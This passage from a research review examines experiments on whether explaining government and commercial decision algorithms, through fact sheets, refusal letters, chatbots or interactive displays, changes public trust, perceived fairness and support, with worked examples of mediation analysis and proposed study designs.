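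Part of the initial gain may come from how the vignettes portrayed officials. In the welfare version, officials took four to six weeks over a standard application and sometimes overlooked documents, while the AI approved simple cases within a day. A comparison with quick and careful officials would probably have favoured the AI less. The benefits also raised trust the most in the welfare case (by 0.67 points), and the risks lowered it the least. Compared with human officials, the dependency and contestability paragraphs lowered trust by 0.24 and 0.20 points, differences small enough to be due to chance. Only the assessability result is clear for trust in the welfare case, although Wuttke and colleagues describe their effects as robust in all three fields.

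The risk paragraphs were also strongly worded. In the tax vignette, participants read in the dependency paragraph that the AI had already made systematic errors whose cause nobody could find, and in the contestability paragraph that the system had become "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". They were reacting to a story about a system that had gone wrong. An agency disclosing the same arrangements might report that two auditors remain and that appeals take four months, which is less alarming and more informative. None of the versions described an AI with working appeals or an independent audit, so the experiment does not show that disclosure itself lowers trust.

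The third outcome is the closest to support for deployment, but it is hard to interpret. Wuttke and colleagues asked whether the state should use more AI, less, or about as much as now. Of those who read about human officials, 45% wanted more, compared with 23% of those who read about AI with benefits. The latter group had just imagined a state that already used AI, so many may have been satisfied with that amount. The answers to the risk versions are less ambiguous, as between 66% and 71% wanted less AI.

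The trust questions have a similar problem. The vignettes asked people to imagine that their country worked in a certain way, and the questions that followed were about "this country". Some people may have been rating the imaginary government rather than their real one. This would explain how half a minute of reading could shift something as general as trust in government by half a point. It would also mean that the effect disappeared when the survey ended, but there was no follow-up survey to test this.

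*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compared people who read about one of these three types of algorithm with a control group. Those who read about a fair algorithm rated its fairness 1.14 points higher than the control group did, and their trust was 0.88 points higher. A discriminatory algorithm scored 1.09 points lower than the control on fairness and 0.92 lower on trust. Surprisingly, an affirmative algorithm, which favours a disadvantaged group, also scored lower, by 0.85 and 0.59 points, and its ratings were not statistically distinguishable from those of the discriminatory one. An agency whose formula favours disadvantaged claimants might therefore find that explaining the formula makes it seem less fair.

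Agencies can also simply assure people that a system is sound. Unlike factual background, an assurance gives people the conclusion without the means to check it. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest used two survey experiments to test whether a government can convince citizens that a particular AI project is trustworthy. They present the experiments as evidence that this approach has limits.

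### What people take from a news story

If explanations are supposed to correct opinions people got from the media, it matters how the media shape those opinions. Framing experiments vary which side of a subject a text emphasises. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) compared two frames in a nationally representative American survey, one presenting AI as social progress and the other as a Pandora's box. People who read the progress frame were more supportive of AI on questions about developing, funding and banning it. The researchers also showed some people pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film characters, but the pictures by themselves made no difference.

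In a German experiment with 862 people, *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* similarly found that a news-style article emphasising progress led to more trust in AI than one emphasising risk. Neither experiment was about whether an agency should score its claimants, and a person can favour funding AI research while objecting to the AMS algorithm.

News about AI may also have a different effect from news about other science. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, gave 1,491 Americans short excerpts from news and science websites about advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. Some excerpts described advances that involved AI, such as software that detects cervical cancer in images, and others described advances that did not. People trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest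 in dating. But the experiment had no group that read nothing, and it did not measure trust beforehand. The gap may only reflect distrust of AI that people already had, so despite the paper's title, the experiment does not establish whether learning about AI raised or lowered trust.

Some of the experiments in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) are closer to the subject, as they were based on newspaper reports of real failures in government benefits. One report concerned Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, as was true, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for the state of Kentucky would be to get such calculations wrong.

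Those who read about the algorithm were more likely to expect another failure (5.32 against 4.84 on a scale from 1 to 7). The gap was about the same when the story was about British social security, and when people with a background in technology read about false fraud accusations in Michigan. Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are much alike. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than human officials are, and a statistical analysis linked this belief to the larger expectation of failure.

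By this account, a resident who had read about Arkansas would be warier of the housing-benefit score in the earlier example, even though a different company had built it from different data. News coverage of one system can affect opinion of another that has had no coverage. General knowledge of the technology does not seem to prevent this. In another experiment, Longoni and colleagues gave participants a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and high scorers generalised from the failure as much as low scorers.

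More specific information did help in a further experiment. Among participants who read that the failed algorithm belonged to a varied group whose members had little in common, the gap between algorithms and people disappeared. This is one of the few results in which the kind of fact that news stories leave out removed an effect of the story. However, the fact appeared in the same short text, so participants never had time to form an opinion without it. They judged how likely a mistake was, but someone can expect a system to make mistakes and still want the government to use it.

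### Moving an average and changing a mind

A rise in average support, which researchers and journalists often describe as people changing their minds, doesn't show how many people did. Suppose that 40 out of 100 residents support the housing-benefit score before reading the agency's twelve pages and 46 support it afterwards. Six opponents may have become supporters while everyone else kept their view, or 20 opponents may have become supporters while 14 supporters became opponents. In the second case, 34 people have reversed their opinion. In the Austrian interviews, many people switched, but total support stayed almost the same.

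Averages can also rise without anybody switching from opposition to support. A resident who moves from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale is less hostile but would still vote no. This affects how we read Margalit and Raviv's result about sceptics, whom they defined as workers whose initial support was below the median. Since the workers were generally opposed at the start, some of those above the median were probably milder opponents. The sceptics moved towards supporting AI, but that shift doesn't show how many ended up in favour. The 12-point difference on illegal construction is better evidence of reversal, because it is a difference in the proportion in favour.

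Some people will switch even if they learn nothing, because they were undecided or answered carelessly the first time. An experiment can allow for this by comparing how often people switch with and without the background information. If 25% of opponents vote yes after reading the background, and 15% do so after reading something unrelated, the background accounts for about 10 percentage points. The comparison does not show which of the switchers would not have switched without the background. An interview like B3's can offer a plausible answer for one person, since B3 named the weights that had caused the change.

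Undoing the effect of earlier coverage is different again. Imagine that chance decides which residents read a critical newspaper article about the score, and later which of them read the background. The percentages in favour might look like this:

| | No background | Background |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 50% | 60% |
| Critical article | 40% | 50% |

The background raises support by 10 points whether or not people read the article, from 40% to 50% among those who did and from 50% to 60% among those who did not. The article lowers support by 10 points with or without the background. Support is therefore the same among people who read both as among people who read neither, because the two separate effects are equal and opposite.

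If the figure in the bottom right corner were 58%, the gap between readers and non-readers would have shrunk from 10 points to 2. The background would then have removed 80% of the article's effect. In general:

share removed = 1 − (article's effect with background ÷ article's effect without it)

If everyone in a before-and-after study reads the same article, researchers can count how many people switch, but they cannot calculate this share. Calculating it requires groups who did not read the article, and the Austrian interviews had none.

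Research on false news has paid more attention to what remains of a story after a correction. One of the main questions in *Misinformation and Its Correction*, a review chapter, is why misinformation persists after it has been corrected. People may accept that a claim was false and still reason as if it were true. This is a reason to expect some of the influence of news coverage to survive a good explanation, but the comparison has limits. The mock article about the AMS algorithm was accurate but incomplete, so background information adds to it rather than replacing something false. Researchers who study corrections also know which belief people should end up with, whereas there is no correct vote here.

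### An experiment that would test reversal

A suitable experiment would first ask people to vote yes or no on a real system they had probably not heard of, and to rate how certain they were. Questions about other policies would disguise the experiment's purpose, as in Margalit and Raviv's first survey. Over the following week, researchers would send participants news stories, randomly assigning them to receive stories about the system or about something else. Several stories on different days would be closer to real coverage than a single page.

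Alternatively, the researchers could record the coverage people choose to read, which no experiment can fully imitate. But people who seek out technology news differ from those who avoid it, and whatever makes them seek it out may also change their opinion. Recording would therefore work best as an addition to random assignment.

After the stories, everyone would vote again. The researchers would then randomly divide each group again, giving half the people factual background and the other half an equally long text on an unrelated subject. Supporters and opponents of the system would need to check the background for accuracy and balance, because a text that described only benefits would repeat the problem with the seven-to-one comments. The researchers would also have to test what people had understood, since many of the Austrian participants had learned little from the sheets.

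Participants would vote straight after receiving the background information and again several weeks later, preferably in a survey that seemed to come from someone else. The later vote would matter most, because if the effect of the background information faded faster than that of the news coverage, the immediate vote would exaggerate what the information had achieved.

The experiment would need to cover several systems, some with better facts to disclose than others, to show whether the direction of the effect depends on those facts or whether explanation tends to push support one way regardless. Support would probably fall if the background revealed that a formula deducted points for being a woman, and might rise if it revealed an effective appeals office.

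Such an experiment would need many participants because it has to measure how much one effect changes another. With 1,500 participants divided equally among the four cells of the table, and votes split roughly evenly, the estimated change in the article's effect would have a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change would require about 3,100 participants per system to complete the experiment. Adjusting for participants' votes from before the stories would make the estimates more precise and reduce that number somewhat.

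Existing studies each contain some of the parts.

| Study | Opinion before the background? | News coverage | Background assigned by chance? | Later follow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmude and colleagues | Yes | One article, the same for everyone | No | No |
| Margalit and Raviv | Yes | None | Yes, but as comments on AI in general | After 4 to 7 days |
| Wuttke and colleagues | No | None | Yes, as a paragraph within the vignette | No |
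| Longoni and colleagues | No | Stories of failures by an algorithm or a person | In one experiment, as a statement within the story | No |

Margalit and Raviv come closest on timing and measurement, and Schmude and colleagues on content, with 36 sheets about a system that an agency planned to use. The two designs would be fairly easy to combine. Workers could read news about the AMS algorithm in one paid task and sort the Austrian fact sheets in another a few days later, while control groups did the same work with unrelated texts. A final survey could show how many people who had formed an opinion from the news voted differently after learning about the algorithm's weights.

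## Randomised experiments on explaining a single decision

In most experiments on explanation, the system has already made its decision. Participants read that an authority or a company has turned someone down, and a randomly chosen group also learns why. Learning the reason usually increases trust and perceived fairness. Findings differ on how much this effect depends on what the explanation contains, and few experiments measure whether participants think the system should be used at all.

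### A refused visa and a suspicion of fraud

An agency can make an algorithm accessible, so that outsiders can inspect it, or explain why it produced a particular result. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested these two kinds of transparency separately. The housing-benefit agency would provide the first by publishing its formula and the second by sending Ines her letter.

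Grimmelikhuijsen drew on procedural justice theory and expected both to increase trust. The experiment used two invented cases. In one, a person is refused a visa, a decision that leaves officials little discretion, or room for their own judgement. In the other, the authorities suspect someone of welfare fraud, where officials have much more discretion.

Explanation had a stronger effect on trust than access did, and part of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker as well as the algorithm. But the effects were not consistent across the two cases, so the study supports explaining some decisions but does not show which ones.

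*A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China. Explanation again increased trust, and transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. Unlike in Grimmelikhuijsen's experiment, access also mattered. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

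Chinese and Dutch citizens may really differ in how much they value access, but a clear effect in one sample and a weak one in the other can also arise by chance. Only a direct test of the difference between the two effects would settle which explanation is right.

The Chinese result on access is hard to attribute to better understanding. People who read in a short scenario that an algorithm is open to inspection do not inspect it, so any rise in their trust does not come from learning how it decides. They may trust it more because they assume that an expert will check it, or that an agency with something to hide would have kept it secret.

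### Advice from the Dutch police

The Dutch police have an online tool for people who think they were victims of trade fraud, for example by a fake web shop. The tool assesses the case and can advise a person not to file a report. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, built a mock version for two experiments, which let them observe what participants chose as well as collect their ratings.

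In the first experiment, 717 people used the mock tool to report an online fraud, and all received the same recommendation. Some also read a procedural explanation of how the algorithm had arrived at the recommendation, some read a rationale for why it applied to this case, and some read both. All the participants then decided whether to file a report. Each kind of explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation.

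The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added a directive explanation, which gave people specific instructions for getting the result they wanted. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2021) called the effect of this explanation on trust "limited but real" in *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, an earlier summary of both experiments. They described the effect of explanation in the first experiment as major and said it varied little between types of explanation.

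That lack of variation is hard to reconcile with the view that understanding produces the trust. People who read only how the tool processes reports learn little about their own case, while those who read only why it advised against a report learn little about the software. If understanding produced the trust, people who got both explanations should trust the advice noticeably more than the others, because they learn the most. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains, which is similar to what procedural justice theory predicts.

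However, every explanation in the experiment contained some relevant information, so each may have improved understanding a little, and that may be enough for people to trust advice about a web shop. Ruling this out would require testing what participants understood, or comparing these explanations with one that contained no information.

Utrecht University's news item *Increasing trust in the police*, an early account of the first experiment, also suggests that the types of explanation differed more, reporting that the rationale had a substantial effect on trust and the procedural explanation only a small one. The police then asked Nieuwenhuizen to rewrite the real tool's messages. The new messages told people, for instance, that they had not yet waited long enough to file a report, or that the police had the web shop on record as trustworthy.

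With the old messages, 72% of people whom the tool advised not to file a report filed one anyway. In the experiment, 9.4% of those who received a rationale did so. The two figures may not be comparable, because the 72% appears to describe users of the real tool, who believed a seller had cheated them, whereas the people in the experiment had lost nothing. The university said at the time that the coming months would show whether the new messages worked as well in practice.

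The new messages also gave people a sensible reason to change their plans. A customer who learns that it is too early to file a report can wait. Understanding probably matters there, but the customer has understood the rule about waiting and may know no more about the algorithm than before.

*Just Like I Thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, reports an experiment in which explanations made no difference to Dutch police officers' trust in a mock predictive policing system. The officers followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement. An officer already has an opinion to compare the advice with, but someone reporting a web shop for the first time probably does not. Results from the general public may therefore be a poor guide to how professionals, such as the counsellors who would have used the AMS algorithm, react to explanations.

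### Five versions of a refusal letter

A much larger German experiment found that the content of an explanation matters a good deal. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) surveyed 4,250 people, chosen to match the population on age, gender and education. Each person read about an asylum seeker wanting to move to a centre near his sister, a mother wanting a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate applying for a master's in psychology.

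The authority's decision came in one of five versions. In the daycare case, every letter told the mother that she could not have a place. The shortest stopped there, and the others added one of the following:

- **A reference to the rules:** the authority allocates places under the applicable regulations.
- **The general rule:** allocation depends on the capacity of the chosen centres, so that children get care close to home on the date the parents want.
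- **The rule and an alternative:** the mother could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.
- **The rule and the cause:** the centres she chose have no free places.

Half the participants saw letters with a human signature, and the other half saw unsigned letters that described the decision as fully automated. After each case, participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each addition raised the average over all three cases, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

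| Addition to the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to the rules | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule and alternative | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule and cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |

For automated decisions, merely referring to the rules had about a quarter of the effect of giving both the rule and the cause. If that quarter comes from making some effort to explain, most of the remaining effect must come from something else in the fuller letters. This need not be understanding, because a letter that mentions the mother's chosen centres also shows that the authority looked at her application, and people may value that attention in itself.

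People rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones whichever letter they read. The gap was more than 0.47 points for the three less specific letters, but only 0.17 when the letter gave the cause and 0.21 when it gave the alternative. In the university and refugee cases, these two letters left no statistically clear gap. An authority could therefore close most of the gap by giving the cause or the alternative in its letters.

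More information did not always raise fairness ratings more. In the university case, the reference to the rules raised them by 0.51 points, while stating the general rule raised them by only 0.17. The admission rule was considerably longer than the rules in the other two cases. Henning and Langenbach think this may have overloaded people, though they cannot confirm this with their design.

The main limitation is that the experiment tested only good reasons. Hardly anyone would call it unfair that a full daycare centre cannot take another child, and none of the letters gave a reason like the ones that changed B3's vote in the Austrian interviews, such as losing points for being a woman. The experiment shows that an acceptable reason makes a refusal seem fairer, but an objectionable one might well make it seem less fair.

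Henning and Langenbach acknowledge that their cases had clear criteria that led directly to the result. They leave open what happens when a decision involves discretion or rests on correlations, as in systems like the AMS algorithm. A reason such as "you live in an area where people with similar records found work less often" is harder to accept than "the centre is full".

### The style of an explanation and the case it explains

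Binns and colleagues ran their experiments several years before most of this research. They gave 325 people in the United Kingdom twelve cases about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts. Every case ended badly for the person concerned. Each participant saw either one of the four explanation styles in all twelve cases or no explanation.

In one case, an insurer refused a 35-year-old driver its lowest price. The case-based explanation described a similar customer who had an accident the following year. The sensitivity explanation gave the share of night driving at which she would have qualified, which was 10%.

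The style of explanation made little difference. It affected how fair people found the process only in the loan cases, where the effect was barely statistically significant. It also affected how appropriate people found the factors used in the decision. Most other effects of style were small compared with the differences between scenarios. Binns and colleagues had earlier interviewed 19 people about scenarios that included an airline removing passengers from an overbooked flight. Almost everyone judged the airline cases very unfair, so the researchers left them out of the online experiments.

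A second group of 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, and the style did affect their ratings. They tended to rate the case-based explanation as less fair, especially compared with the sensitivity explanation. A claimant who receives a single letter from a benefits agency has no other explanation to compare it with, although someone applying to several lenders might.

Binns and colleagues concluded that there may be no best way to explain an algorithmic decision. This does not contradict the finding that an explanation is better than none, because their main tests compared four explanation styles with one another. The result also may not mean that people ignore what an explanation says, because every participant read a description of the person that listed the facts the system used. Anyone who objected to the use of age or gender could do so whatever the style. One interviewee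 said, "You don't choose where you're born, you don't choose your gender".

The kind of decision can also matter more than the content of the explanation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2018 American experiment in which people found algorithms and human managers about equally fair at assigning and scheduling work. They found algorithms less fair than managers at hiring and evaluating employees, partly because they thought software lacked intuition. Telling a rejected applicant which qualification was missing does not address that objection.

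### How much to tell a rejected borrower

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, varied how much information people received and which kinds of explanation it included. Their 397 participants, recruited online, were 26 years old on average, and almost half were students. Each read about two people who had been refused a home loan by a real machine-learning model, which the researchers had trained on records of past applications.

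One group learned only that the lender had refused the loan. A second group also saw the factors the system considered, including income, credit history, marital status and gender. A third group saw these factors ranked by importance, with credit history first and gender last. The last group saw all of this and three changes that would each have led to approval, such as asking for a smaller loan.

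Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how adequate the information was, which Schoeffer and colleagues call informational fairness, and how trustworthy the system seemed.

| Information | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Factors | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Factors and ranking | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Factors, ranking and changes | 3.68 | 3.51 |

Trustworthiness rose about half as much as informational fairness. No single step raised it by enough to rule out chance, but the larger jumps did, such as the one from the refusal alone to the ranking. The first group was also not told that the decision was automated, so part of the difference between it and the others may come from that disclosure.

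Schoeffer and colleagues used a statistical model to split the effect of information on trustworthiness into two paths. One runs through informational fairness. Each step up in the amount of information raised informational fairness by 0.37, and each point of informational fairness went with 0.78 more trustworthiness. Multiplying the two gives 0.29. The other path is what remains of the effect once informational fairness is held constant, and it was slightly negative:

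total effect = 0.37 × 0.78 − 0.09 ≈ 0.20

Among people who felt equally well informed, those who had seen more of the system trusted it a little less. Judging from their comments, this may be because many thought that gender, education or marital status had no place in a loan decision. Some assumed that a system that considered gender must be using it against women, and several felt better once they saw that gender came last in the ranking.

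The two paths need careful interpretation because the experiment randomised how much information people received, but not how well informed they felt. Someone who generally trusts banks might give high ratings for both informational fairness and trust. The analysis therefore cannot show that feeling informed leads to trust, which is an assumption of the model. Informational fairness is also a self-rating rather than a test of understanding.

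The researchers did not set out to make the lender's system especially good or bad. They recommend repeating the experiment with a trustworthy system and an untrustworthy one. Ideally, more explanation would make people feel better informed about both but lower their trust in the untrustworthy one. If trust rose for both, explanations would be encouraging people to rely on a system that did not deserve it.

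### Explanations in conversation

A letter gives people no chance to ask follow-up questions, and Schoeffer's participants had many. Of those who saw only the refusal, 79% said they lacked the information to judge whether the procedure was fair, and many wanted to know why the lender had refused. People who saw the factors asked why the lender had chosen those and ignored others. Those who saw the ranking asked what thresholds an applicant had to meet. Even among those given the most information, 22% wanted more.

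A chatbot based on a language model, software that generates text in reply to what a person writes, could answer such questions one at a time. Henning and Langenbach suggest that explaining through communication might do more for trust than just providing information. The experiments described so far do not test this. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues intend their findings to inform systems including chatbots, but they varied the type of explanation and did not compare a conversation with a letter. The 2023 study by Schmude's group included conversations, but it was small and measured fairness.

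Using a chatbot to explain a decision also makes the experiment harder to interpret. Researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot, but participants choose what to ask it, and those who see high risks in a system tend to ask about the motives behind it. Two participants in the same group might therefore read quite different explanations. If the group's trust rose, it would be hard to tell whether the answers had persuaded people or they had just liked getting a reply.

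An experiment could give one group a letter, a second group a chatbot that can only restate the letter, and a third group a chatbot with access to the details of the case. Comparing the first two groups would show the value of getting a reply, and comparing the last two would show the value of the extra information. The researchers would have to check every chatbot answer against the decision system's actual calculation, because a language model can give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

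### From one refusal to the whole system

These experiments mostly measured trust or perceived fairness, and their definitions of trust differed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2021 review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that many defined trust incompletely or not at all. The police experiments also recorded whether people followed the advice, which is a form of decision acceptance. None of these outcomes is support for deployment, which researchers could measure by adding one question. For example, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* had people separately rate an algorithm's fairness, its objectivity, their trust in it and their support for it.

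The scenarios also assume that an agency already uses an algorithm, and participants judge how the agency has treated one person. Someone can find the letter clear and the refusal correct and still think that an official should have made the decision. In a survey cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 56% of people found automated risk scores in parole decisions unacceptable, and 57% found automated screening of job applicants' résumés unacceptable. A better letter to a rejected applicant would not necessarily change these respondents' minds. The full title of *Even explanations will not help* (2025), a study of predictive policing, describes the system as "fundamentally biased", which is an objection to the whole system rather than to any one result.

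Accurate reasons for single decisions can hide what a voter would most want to know. Suppose the housing-benefit agency selects 100 claimants for checks and writes to each of them that the main reason was two recent changes of address. Every letter is true. But 60 of the 100 had moved because their landlords evicted them, although evicted tenants make up only 10% of all claimants. No recipient could discover this from their own letter. A system explanation could include it, and support for the system might then fall, even if every recipient had found their own letter fair.

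Experiments like these also focus on unfavourable decisions. Binns and colleagues chose refusals deliberately, as did Schoeffer and colleagues, because people are more likely to ask for reasons when they have lost something. Residents voting on a system have to consider everyone it affects, including people who get their money sooner because officials have fewer claims to check. They might also consider whether a duty to explain would improve the system. According to Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis found that public organisations often improve their algorithmic processes because they have to give insight into them. An experiment that changes only the letter and not the algorithm cannot measure this benefit.

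Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, came closer to the question of deployment by explaining systems instead of single decisions. They surveyed nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy. Each person evaluated six systems, from fields including health, finance, employment and public services, and the experiment tested the effect of adding a non-technical explanation to the neutral description. The explanations made people modestly more willing to delegate decisions to the systems, but concerns about privacy persisted. Most of the increase came through more favourable attitudes to the systems, and less of it through changes in what people believed about them.

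## Whether understanding carries the effect

Many of the experiments found that an explanation made people more trusting or more willing to let an algorithm decide. Better understanding may be the reason, but people may also just have appreciated the effort to explain. A simple model of mediation separates understanding from other reasons:

total effect = direct effect + a × b

In this formula, a is the effect of the explanation on understanding, and b is the effect of each extra unit of understanding on support. Their product is the part of the explanation's effect on support that comes through understanding. The direct effect is the rest, including any effect through causes the researchers did not measure. If understanding drives acceptance, a and b must both be positive, and their product must be a large part of the total effect.

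### A worked example

Suppose the housing-benefit agency tests its twelve-page explanation on 2,000 residents. It gives the explanation to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and gives the others twelve pages about recycling. Everyone then takes a short test about the scoring system and votes on it.

| | Passed the test | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Pages about recycling | 20% | 46% |
| Explanation | 60% | 56% |

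The explanation raised support by 10 percentage points and the pass rate by 40, so a is 0.40. Within each group, residents who passed the test were 20 points more likely to vote yes than those who failed. If understanding caused that gap, b is 20 points, and the formula gives:

10 = 2 + 0.40 × 20

Understanding would account for 8 of the 10 points, and the agency could announce that residents support the system once they understand it.

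The total effect and a are reliable, because chance decided who got the explanation. But chance did not decide who passed the test. Imagine that half of the 1,000 residents who got the explanation already trusted the agency, and that they read it more carefully than the others:

| Residents who got the explanation | Number | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the agency, passed | 450 | 324 (72%) |
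| Trusted the agency, failed | 50 | 36 (72%) |
| Distrusted the agency, passed | 150 | 60 (40%) |
| Distrusted the agency, failed | 350 | 140 (40%) |

In this version, understanding changed nobody's vote. Among trusting residents, those who passed and those who failed voted yes at the same rate, and the same was true among distrustful residents. Yet 384 of the 600 residents who passed voted yes (64%), compared with 176 of the 400 who failed (44%), because most of those who passed had trusted the agency from the start. If the same is true of the recycling group, b is zero, the direct effect accounts for all 10 points, and the agency would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a properly randomised experiment.

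Education can distort b in the opposite direction. Graduates may do better on the test and also dislike the scoring of benefit claimants for reasons that long predate the explanation. Understanding would then appear to reduce support, even if the explanation had made every graduate slightly more favourable.

Researchers can ask residents about trust and education beforehand and compare those who are alike in both, but this corrects b only for the traits they asked about. Short tests also usually make b look smaller than it is, because some people who understood nothing pass by guessing.

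The formula also treats all understanding as equal. One resident might learn that the score singles out evicted tenants, and another that the appeals office overturns mistakes within a week. Both would understand the system better, but what they learned would probably affect their votes differently.

### More understanding, the same trust

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 199 people, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, to different explanations of an algorithm, and tested their understanding and measured their trust. The algorithm sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. The researchers built it for the experiment from made-up student profiles.

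A control group saw only a list of the fifteen attributes the algorithm considered. The other participants got one of four displays. Interactive displays let them change an applicant's details and see the effect on the decision, while static displays let them browse a fixed set of applicants. Each type came in a "white-box" version, with a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, and a "black-box" version without the chart.

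Participants then answered twelve questions, with a bonus for correct answers. In one, they had to choose which of two higher test scores would help an applicant more. Others concerned attributes whose names the researchers had hidden to prevent answers based on common sense. The table compares each display with the control group, which averaged 4.63 correct answers and rated its trust at 4.46 out of 7. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

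| Display | Correct answers (out of 12) | Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, interactive | +2.87* | +0.69* | +0.05 |
| Black-box, interactive | +2.31* | +0.64* | +0.24 |
| White-box, static | +1.34* | +0.30 | +0.24 |
| Black-box, static | +0.55 | +0.28 | +0.02 |

The display that taught people the most hardly changed their trust. If it affected trust only through understanding, then b, the effect of understanding on trust, should be close to zero. But the experiment had only about 40 people per group, and the results for that display are compatible with a true change in trust of anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.6 points. At the top of that range, each extra correct answer would raise trust by about 0.2 points, a modest effect that would add up for someone who learned a lot.

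A total effect of zero can also result from two effects that cancel out, and the hidden attributes may have caused something like this. One participant complained that "the mystery variables have a lot of weight" and could not fully trust the algorithm without knowing what they were. Cheng and colleagues reply that every group saw the hidden attributes, so the attributes cannot explain differences between groups. But unlike the control group, people with the better displays could see how much weight the attributes carried, which may have offset some of the trust they would otherwise have gained.

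Participants' comments suggest a simpler reason: learning how the algorithm weighs test scores does not address some of their objections. One participant thought the algorithm was reliable because it considered so many factors, but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Another wanted to make a case to an admissions officer in person.

Familiarity with technology could also distort b in this experiment. Participants with more familiarity reported understanding the algorithm better and trusted it more, although they did no better on the test. Self-reported understanding and trust could therefore be correlated even if neither affected the other.

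Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) found the opposite for interactive explanations in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*. In their laboratory study, 80 people aged 18 to 35 advised a fictional customer about the price of her car insurance. Everyone could see how much each of her details had raised or lowered the price, and one group got only this information. A second group could also sort the details and look up what she would have paid if one were different, such as her car. A third got added context, such as why insurers consider each detail and that gender did not affect the price. A fourth got both additions.

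People with the interactive features answered 14.7 of 22 questions correctly, compared with 15.1 for people without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they were more satisfied with the explanation (4.53 against 4.11 on a scale from 1 to 6). Added context raised satisfaction more, from 3.96 to 4.68. It also raised test scores by about one question, though that increase was not quite statistically significant.

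Bove and colleagues suggest that people expect so little openness from insurers that any effort pleases them. The interactive displays also differed between the two experiments. In the admissions study, people could try out any combination of details, which gave them practice at predicting decisions, the task they were then tested on. In the insurance study, people looked up prices for one customer, then had to identify which details counted and whether they would affect another customer in the same way. Even the most basic version in that study was a fairly full explanation, so people had less left to learn.

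Neither experiment measured support for deployment. Satisfaction is not a substitute, because people can be satisfied with an explanation that convinces them the price is unfair.

### Feeling informed without learning

People can feel that they understand an algorithm without learning anything about it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2025) found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that believing an explanation was available gave people an illusory sense of understanding, even if they never read it. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment, and found that the illusion could lead people to rely on the algorithm's results without good reason.

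An agency could therefore raise self-reported understanding by adding a link marked "How we calculate your score", whatever the link led to. Tested understanding would stay the same, so *a* would be zero and any change in support would be a direct effect. This might help explain why the type of explanation made so little difference in the Dutch police experiments. The illusion also depended on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively. Claimants do not operate the housing-benefit score, so the link might affect them less than it would affect customers of an investment app.

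Research on medicine gives the sense of understanding a larger role. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, argue that patients resist medical AI because algorithms seem like black boxes, while patients wrongly believe they understand how human doctors decide. *Understanding resistance to medical AI* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2021), a short summary of the research, reports that brief interventions aimed at this sense of understanding made people more willing to use medical AI.

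A chart on a conference poster by Cadario (2020) gives an idea of the size of the effect, on scales from 1 to 7:

| | Felt understanding, without → with intervention | Willingness to use, without → with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.20 → 5.71 | 4.61 → 5.31 |
| Human doctor | 5.31 → 5.79 | 5.18 → 5.32 |

With the intervention, people were as willing to use the algorithm as they were to use the doctor. If the whole gain in willingness came from people feeling that they understood the algorithm better, each extra point of felt understanding would have raised willingness by about 0.46 points (0.70 ÷ 1.51). But explaining how an algorithm reaches a diagnosis may also persuade people that it is accurate or careful, and the chart doesn't show how much each effect contributed. Patients were also considering a service for themselves, whereas claimants who feel they understand a fraud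 score may be no more willing to have officials use it on them.

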